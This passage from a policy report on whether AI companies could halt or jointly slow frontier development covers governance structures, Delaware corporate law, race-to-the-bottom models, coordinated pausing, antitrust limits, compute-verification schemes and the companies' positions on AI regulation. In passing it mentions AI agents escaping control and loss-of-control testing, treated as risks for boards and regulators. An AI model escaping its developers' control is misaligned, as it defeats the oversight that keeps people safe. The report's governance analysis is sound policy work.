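Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's public benefit status. Its IPO was the largest ever, and the share price jumped on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might value the shares less because of that status. Investors may accept that Anthropic might one day put safety ahead of their returns, or they may equally have bought because they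 don't believe it will.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

As a division of Alphabet, Google DeepMind has no independent board that could stop a model. Its founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google in 2014, but Google never published the members' names. The founders later negotiated for a separate legal structure, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended those talks in 2021.

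Pichai could halt a Gemini model, but his job is less secure than Amodei's. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held more than half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, so they could replace the directors if they disagreed with him. They could also have him removed if he refused to halt one. Hassabis can advise, but as the unit's chairman he has no comparable power over Alphabet.

Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX. Either man could halt his company's best model tomorrow and shareholders could not remove him for it, so impatient investors are not a good excuse for being reluctant to slow down. Shareholders also could not force either man to stop. Both companies signed the White House accord, which calls for independent board oversight, but a director who opposes a controlling shareholder can expect to lose the seat.

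| Company | Whose support the chief executive needs for a halt | Who inside the structure could force one | Main obstacle to forcing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's directors | The Safety and Security Committee, for releases; the Foundation, by replacing directors | Most Foundation directors may also run the company |
| Anthropic | Most of the founders and the Trust's directors | The Trust, by replacing directors | Founders and employees can overrule it |
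| Google | Page and Brin | Page and Brin | No separate safety body has the power |
| Meta | Nobody | Nobody but Zuckerberg | One person controls the votes |
| SpaceXAI | Nobody | Nobody but Musk | One person controls the votes |

### What the law lets directors do

American courts give company directors considerable freedom to choose a less profitable course. Under the business judgement rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interest. A shareholder who sues merely because they think a decision was foolish will therefore normally lose.

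*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) shows how much freedom courts can give a company's leaders to pass up revenue. The Chicago Cubs refused to install floodlights, although other teams earned more by playing at night. The majority owner, Philip Wrigley, thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. A minority shareholder sued. The Illinois appeals court refused to intervene because it saw no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest, and noted that a declining neighbourhood might eventually harm the team too.

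A Delaware court described a limit in *eBay v. Newmark* in 2010. The founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had adopted measures against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly to protect their site's public-service culture. The court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot openly adopt a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. So Pichai would be in a weaker legal position if he said he was halting Gemini for humanity at shareholders' expense than if he said an accident could ruin Alphabet.

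He would usually be able to say the second thing honestly. Take Anthropic's figures as an example, and suppose that a dangerous model could wipe out the company's entire $1.5 trillion value. A halt of one quarter would forgo about $8 billion in revenue by the earlier estimate, and a year's halt about $127 billion:

One quarter: $8 billion ÷ $1.5 trillion ≈ 0.5%

One year: $127 billion ÷ $1.5 trillion ≈ 8.5%

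If the shorter halt removed the danger, shareholders would gain from it whenever the chance of disaster was above about 0.5%. This calculation overstates the cost because it uses lost revenue, which is larger than lost profit. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. That estimate covers every developer's AI, though, and much of the danger would remain if Anthropic stopped alone. The financial case for a company to halt is strongest when the danger comes from its own model.

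#### What public benefit status adds

Public benefit status removes most of the remaining legal doubt about a halt. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Musk's purchase of Twitter. He told the Associated Press that Musk had offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run it (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public against the price.

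Public benefit corporation status does much less to force a halt. Under Delaware law, directors meet their balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and such that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it. A board that kept training a risky model because it feared a rival would build a worse one could probably pass that test. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty, even if a model harms them.

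Shareholders in a listed company can sue the directors if they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, that is about 24,100 shares, so a few wealthy campaigners could buy enough to sue. They would probably lose unless they could show that the directors had barely considered the danger.

Directors of any Delaware company also have a duty to watch for serious risks. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. In 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors because, on the facts alleged, they had made no real effort to monitor food safety at board level. An AI company's board that never asked about escaped agents would risk a similar suit. But the duty is mainly to have a warning system and respond to its warnings in good faith, which a board can do without halting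 anything.

A company can also give up its public benefit status. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped the status by May 2024. In Delaware, shareholders can drop it by majority vote unless the company's charter requires more. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that "the real test" will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

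### Lenders, partners and staff

The contracts behind Anthropic's spending commitments may restrain Amodei more than its shareholders can. According to Mills, some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand for Claude. Missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on others, and it might then have to repay debt early and lose access to computing. Anthropic has plenty of cash, so a short halt would be unlikely to cause a default, but a halt of a year or more could, because the company would keep paying for capacity it had expected to use for training.

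Some of the debt would also keep growing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic can pay for chips with notes whose interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion and repaid nothing, the debt would grow by about $3.8 billion in a year.

Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A halt that froze revenue might therefore reduce Anthropic's funding when the company needed it. Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing and competes with it. If Claude's progress stopped, Google would lose as an investor but could gain customers for Gemini. Google has no votes at Anthropic, but it can still influence the company, as Microsoft influenced OpenAI in 2023 without a board seat.

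The founders' own wealth is also at stake. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of this wealth. A halt that cut the share price by a quarter would cost each founder $5 billion on paper, $4 billion of which would have gone to good causes. The pledge reduces the personal temptation to carry on, but it also gives founders a more respectable reason to carry on, since a higher share price means more money to give away.

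Karpf objected in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Going public does create new pressure, because employees and customers can now see from the share price each day how investors judge Amodei's decisions. OpenAI will face the same pressure if it lists next year. But the sale also raised cash that could fund Anthropic through a halt, and the founders had arranged their voting rights beforehand so that shareholders could not remove them. Amodei also announced the training delay soon after trading began, when a chief executive afraid of investors' reaction might have kept quiet.

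Employees are harder to protect against. Many hold shares, and most could quickly find work at a rival, so a long halt might lose a company the people it needs to make its models safe. That gives employees some power over a leader who wants to stop and over a board that wants to force a leader to stop. OpenAI's staff used that power to bring Altman back in 2023, and the fear of losing researchers may have pushed the company towards a pause in the summer of 2026.

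## Whether rival companies can agree to slow down

Even if a chief executive persuaded the board, the investors and the staff to accept a halt, other companies might carry on. Researchers worked out much of the logic of this problem years before ChatGPT. An agreement between competitors to slow down may also break American law.

### Why teams in a race take risks

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

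In the model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A disaster hurts the team that causes it as much as it hurts everyone else, so teams cut corners only because they might otherwise lose.

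Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

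(*s* × *e*) ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. More enmity between teams makes losing worse for each of them. The race is safer when skill matters more to the outcome, because cutting corners then gains a team little.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas with μ set at 2.

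| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The right-hand column is high because a leader who can see a rival close behind is afraid to be careful. If the leader has a safety level of *s* and is ahead by *d*, the second team must lower its own safety level to *s* − *d* to overtake, and its payoff is then also *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *d* ÷ *e*, and if *s* is any higher, the second team will take the risk and try to overtake. So a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, which is close to Amodei's rule about China.

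The race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than when they know more. However, when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own. Extra teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

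Today's AI companies are probably closest to the right-hand column, since they can test each other's released models. But the model describes a race with a single finish line, in which teams choose their precautions without any agreement. Armstrong and colleagues say that an agreement could move teams away from these results, and that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. News that a rival is close to a breakthrough may speed up the race, while proof that the rival has kept its promise may slow it. Evaluators inside a company could confirm that it has kept its promise without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough.

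### When cooperation is likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, list five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by taking advantage of others' cooperation.
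- They all lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

Trust matters less when the other conditions are good. In the assurance game described at the start of this report, a company needed to think its rival more than 50% likely to slow down before it would do the same. That assumed a company slowing alone got nothing. If it got 0.5 instead, it would slow down whenever

3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/3

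A company can limit such losses by promising only a short pause, as OpenAI's two-week pause in August suggests, or by finding out quickly when a rival cheats.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet in 2026. If AI can speed up AI development, a company that secretly kept going for a few months might gain a lead that nobody could close. But Askell and colleagues point out that being first is often worth less than companies suppose, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They therefore suggest correcting false beliefs about AI development that make people race. Their other three strategies are to work together on shared research problems, open up more development to oversight, and reward companies that meet higher safety standards.

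For most of the paper, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they say they don't believe this and that treating companies this way can make it true. This is awkward for critics such as Karpf, who may be right that Amodei puts commercial ambition first. If Karpf convinced Altman of this, Altman would have less reason to slow down.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published a more practical proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. Felstead summarises its five steps:

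1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, does not release them, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers hear about the result, and they too stop developing and releasing similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
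5. Developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Companies' own safety frameworks create a temptation to declare a dangerous model safe. Coordinated pausing would weaken that temptation because a company's rivals would stop too, so it would not fall behind by reporting its test results honestly.

The word "similar" is the weak point, because a company whose own model had passed every test might have to stop when another company's model failed, and it would have a strong incentive to argue that the two models were different. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026, for example, roughly matches the first two steps. The third would have required Anthropic and Google to pause any of their own models that were similar to Astra, and Anthropic saw no need to pause.

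### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some kinds of agreement automatically, or *per se*, whatever reasons the companies give, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm.

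Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead considers how the law would apply to each.

| Version | What the companies do | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to have their models tested and to pause when any of them fails | Considerable risk, because it looks like an agreement to limit output |
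| Mutual auditor | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor, and promises to pause if its own or a rival's model fails | Uncertain; objective tests by an independent auditor might persuade a court to use the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirements | They obey a law or regulation | No violation |

Companies may watch each other and slow down at the same time, as long as they have not agreed to do so, openly or tacitly. If Anthropic and OpenAI each decided separately to delay training their next models in the autumn of 2026, they did nothing wrong, but the same delays could have been illegal if the companies had agreed on them. Complying with a legal requirement to slow down is safe because the government, not the competitors, has decided to limit output.

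Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and "start assisting" it could raise antitrust problems. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but it would need the rival's consent to assist it, and Felstead thinks a court might see the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

#### Would a court count safety?

A court might strike down an agreement to pause even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be too dangerous, and left such judgements to Congress.

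An AI company would face a similar problem. Slower progress harms competition, but a smaller risk of catastrophe doesn't obviously help it. The companies could argue that customers want safe models but cannot judge safety themselves, so a common standard helps the market work. That argument seems much stronger for shared tests than for a six-month pause.

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety work, such as testing each other's models or reporting accidents. The 1993 National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some of this work. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss for companies that register a project. But the law does not cover agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, transparent, open to review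 and tied to a specific danger.

Until December 2024, antitrust officials had guidelines on when competitors could work together. They presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three comparable research efforts remained independent of it. That makes sense for ordinary research, but an agreement to slow down is most useful when every strong rival joins, which leaves none outside it to preserve competition.

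### The waiver that companies asked for

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver to begin work on safety. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that on 15 September the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but his agency is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law.

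Three days later, four people with paid AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent subscribers across the country. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the case rests on public statements, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei showed he knew the legal risk by asking for a waiver, and that Altman showed intent by going ahead without one.

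The case looks weak on the evidence in the complaint, because none of the replies accepted a limit on what any company would build or sell. The leaders' promises are vague, which makes them hard to rely on and hard to sue over. A more exact promise would reassure the public more, but it would also give the plaintiffs a much better case.

So the companies' lawyers have a good reason to discourage them from publishing precise terms for a joint pause. But the leaders could put the same terms in a draft law and send it to Congress. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an antitrust exemption.

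The money at stake in such a case might be smaller than the companies' caution suggests. Suppose that a court found that a slowdown had made subscriptions worth $2 a month less to 50 million people for six months. Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases receive three times their loss:

50 million × $2 × 6 × 3 = $1.8 billion

That is only about 1% of the cash and credit that Anthropic had even before its share sale. But a court could also order the companies to end the slowdown, and the Justice Department can prosecute executives, who face up to ten years in prison. The department seems unlikely to prosecute anyone over a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but few executives would want to rely on that while the president opposes a slowdown.

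#### Who supports an exemption

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. This request is much broader than the one in Amodei's essay, which covered only certain conversations. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) also reject it, calling it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

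A narrower proposal has support from both parties. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July that would let AI labs share information about threats. The bill would help companies warn each other about a dangerous model but would not let them agree to stop building one.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists in November whether AI companies needed special protection to slow down together. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

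A favourable letter would not stop private lawsuits, and an administration that calls the companies' request "moat-digging" might not write one. But an application would cost little, and the companies would have to describe exactly what they wanted to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), an antitrust lawyer argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the talk of waivers suggests. If so, the law is an excuse for not agreeing on a pause, but not for failing to share test results or design the inspections a pause would need.

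### What the companies have done together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum pays for safety research and helps its members agree on general principles. In March 2025 it announced that members would share information about risks, though Felstead found very few public details of how this works. Musk's AI company was not a member when Felstead wrote in 2025.

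OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models. This took trust between rivals, but they tested only models that were already public, so neither could have delayed the other's release. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes a further deal that the two companies nearly made. Exchanging unreleased models would be much more useful for a pause, because a company could warn its rival before a launch. But it would also reveal how far ahead the rival was, which can make a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

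#### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter does not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted only the ability to pause later, not a pause now.

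The letter eventually had 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, several of Anthropic's founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Amodei is the only head of a large frontier developer among the 20 names at the top. Altman, Hassabis, Musk, Zuckerberg and Pichai are not among those 20, and they probably did not sign, since the organisers put famous names first.

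Employees signed the letter, not companies, and the organisers say the signatories' comments are personal. Anthropic came closest to endorsing the letter as a company, since its chief executive signed and it had asked in June for a way to make a pause possible. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed in July, but two months later Zuckerberg rejected any industry-wide coordination, so a chief scientist's signature may commit an employer to very little.

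The letter may still have made an agreement easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In game theory, this means everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher at OpenAI who privately wants to slow down learns from the letter that hundreds of people at rival companies may feel the same. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

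#### From talks to a standards body

Some rival companies may have started moving toward an agreement to slow down. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with its two main competitors on safety problems. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the work had been going on for several weeks, so it began before Amodei's essay.

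The three companies also plan to create a body, without government oversight, to set safety standards by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standards body might slow companies down without explicitly limiting progress. For example, if its standard required two months of tests before a company could use a new model for research, every member would have to wait that long. The 1993 law gives standards bodies some protection, and a court would probably view a testing rule more favorably than a bare agreement to wait. But a rule that the three leading companies wrote for themselves would revive the suspicion that they wanted to burden smaller rivals.

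None of this cooperation is known to have limited any company's output. The forum's members can release what they like, the 2025 tests came after release, and the letter is a request for the government to act. The training delays of autumn 2026 did limit output, but each company announced its own delay.

### What rivals would have to see

To make an agreement work, companies would need a way to check on each other, and the right method depends on what they have promised. A ban on very large training runs is the easiest promise to check, because such runs need thousands of expensive chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain how governments could check compliance with such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to stop developing superintelligence.

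Their draft treaty would forbid any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. This is a strict limit, since some well-known models of 2025 used four or five times as much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, and anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (a standard Nvidia chip) would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips until engineers had built tamper-proof monitors into them.

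The limit of 16 chips may sound absurdly low, but it leaves a wide margin of safety. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. A secret group of 16 would need about four years to reach the forbidden size:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4 years

Anyone who cheated would therefore need far more chips, which are harder to hide. Better training methods would gradually weaken this protection, because they produce stronger models from the same number of calculations. For that reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, although counting chips is much easier than finding out what a few researchers are working on.

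Companies could use some of the same methods without a treaty, and some companies already have part of the evidence. SpaceX and Google rent computing capacity to rivals, so each knows roughly how much a rival rents from it, but not how much capacity the rival has elsewhere or what it uses the chips for.

#### Why pacing is harder to check than a halt

To check that a company was observing the waiting period Amodei proposes, an inspector would have to know how the company was using its new model as well as how many chips were running. A data centre where Claude answers customers' questions may look much like one where Claude designs experiments for the next Claude. Inspectors would need records of how staff used the model, and some way to tell whether the records were complete. A waiting period may therefore need the most intrusive inspections, even though it is the mildest kind of restraint.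 A company that had promised to switch off its training clusters would only have to show that they were off.

Rivals should not see most of this information. Exchanging release dates or detailed research plans could break antitrust law, and companies that learned exactly how close the race was might take more risks. Independent inspectors could avoid both problems by looking at everything and telling the other companies only whether each had kept its promise. The inspectors would also have to report quickly, because a company that learned of a rival's cheating after two weeks could recover, but one that learned after six months might not.

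The embedded evaluators at Anthropic could become inspectors of this kind, but Anthropic currently has no agreement with rivals for them to enforce. They would also need to check for computing power the company was renting elsewhere, perhaps under another name.

#### Who would stay outside

Three companies back the planned standards body, and they do not include Meta, SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. If those three paused for long, Meta could take the lead. SpaceXAI might be easier to bring in, since Musk endorsed Amodei's essay.

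Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers in the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. By these estimates, a pause among American companies could allow enough time to fix a particular model, but probably not the "year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment research.

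Governments could pressure a company that refused to join a slowdown, for example by cutting off its supply of chips. The companies have much less power to do this themselves. If Google and SpaceX jointly refused to lease computing capacity to a rival until it agreed to slow down, they would be organising a boycott, which antitrust law also often forbids.

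## How the companies have dealt with governments

A government can lawfully order every developer in its territory to slow down at once, which rival companies mostly can't do. Leaders who say competition stops them from slowing down ought to welcome laws that create this power. Since 2023, lawmakers in California, New York and Europe have proposed rules of varying strength, and the companies have had to take a position on them.

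### Four laws as tests

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should set up an agency to license the most capable models, with the power to revoke licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

Between those two hearings, California nearly passed a law that would have done some of what Altman had first asked for. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and they could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. In May 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta promised in Seoul not to deploy models whose risks they couldn't contain.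 That summer all three opposed SB 1047, which would have made a similar promise enforceable. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should set the rules, though no comparable bill was close to passing there.

Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener changed it. The company wanted the state to punish companies for harm they had caused, not to judge their precautions in advance, and it wanted him to drop a planned new agency. Wiener accepted many of the changes. Under the amended bill, California's attorney general could no longer sue over careless practices before a catastrophe, but could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Musk backed the bill, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. Newsom vetoed the bill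 that September.

Amodei has since said that Anthropic was wary of strict rules at the time because nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear. A law written in advance, he argued, might have added paperwork and missed the real risks. That is a good argument against a law that prescribes particular tests, but SB 1047 let each company write its own safety plan. Anthropic's main change also weakened the part of the bill most relevant to a halt. The threat of a later lawsuit is a weak safeguard against catastrophe, which was also the problem with Sacks's reliance on liability.

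Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much milder and became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The law doesn't let the state stop a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic now takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had signed up to European or federal arrangements instead.

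New York's RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the bill could impose multimillion-dollar fines for technical breaches. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text close to California's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

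The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of the four laws. *Time* magazine found that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he took this back within days. Under the final Act, the European Commission can have a dangerous general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn from the market, and can fine its developer up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue. For OpenAI that would be about $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue, so the power to withdraw a model is the greater threat.

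| Company | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law 2025) | RAISE Act (law 2025) | EU code of practice for the AI Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Supported | Critical, then supported the weaker version | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought another way to comply | Supported the weaker version | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse | Opposed through a trade group | Signed |
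| Meta | Opposed | Did not endorse; called it a positive step once it was law | Opposed through a trade group | Refused |
| xAI | Musk in favour | No prominent position | No prominent position | Signed only the safety chapter |

The companies accepted duties to publish information much more readily than rules that could have kept a model off the market. Signing the European code is weak evidence that a company changed its mind, because the Act applies to it whether or not it signs. Anthropic was consistently friendlier to regulation than OpenAI, Google or Meta. But both American bills that would have banned dangerous releases were weakened after companies, including Anthropic, objected.

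### Money for and against regulation

By early 2026, most of the AI industry's political donations supported fewer rules. A political committee called Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally, along with his wife. Meta had put about $65 million into its own committees for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

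The first two sums total $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. This comparison somewhat overstates its opponents' advantage, because Public First Action hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million from all its donors. Even at the top of that range, the other side would have had about two and a half times as much. The figures cover money raised or committed early in the campaign, not final spending.

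Leading the Future says it wants one national framework instead of fifty state ones, which is a respectable position if the national framework is strong. But its first target was Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress, and anyone who wanted a strong federal law would have had reason to help him win. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes a year in which opponents disrupted executive orders, tried to override state laws and stalled a federal framework.

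Brockman's donations are awkward for OpenAI because he signed the White House accord on the company's behalf in September, and in November he and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind during the year, but a donation of similar size to the other side would be better evidence of that than an essay. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses.

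### Three plans for a regulator

Within a five-week period ending in July 2026, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman each published a plan for regulation. Axios found that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, the United States to lead a single system, and no broad crackdown on other kinds of AI. They disagreed about who could block a model.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
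| Existing body he would copy | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground aircraft | FINRA, which American brokers fund and a federal agency oversees | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites |
| Who would run it | The federal government | The industry, under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
| Who could block a model | The government, from the first day | Nobody at first; voluntary reviews could later become a condition of sale | The forum, indirectly, by refusing to certify a company or country and limiting its access to models and markets |

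Amodei's June plan would stop a dangerous release fastest. A qualified outsider would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the model or reverse its release, but only because of those dangers. Amodei also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The plan covered only the release of models, not their training. He wrote that tougher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

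Under Hassabis's plan, a company could at first ignore a bad review and release its model anyway. But the plan could start without an act of Congress, and the new body could later coordinate a slowdown. Altman's plan is the only one of the three built around other countries, but the IAEA is a discouraging precedent for a halt. The IAEA can report a country that breaks the rules, but it depends on other governments to act. The strength of a similar forum for AI would depend on its members' willingness to cut off a customer or an ally.

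Altman called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful", Musk called it "a good starting point" and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. It is also the plan that would have required the least of them in its first year.

### When Washington stopped a model

By the time Hassabis published his plan, the government had already shown that it could take a model off the market without a new agency. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and early government access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, previously used on chips, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, because officials feared that hackers would use them. Anthropic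 put the models back on sale on 1 July.

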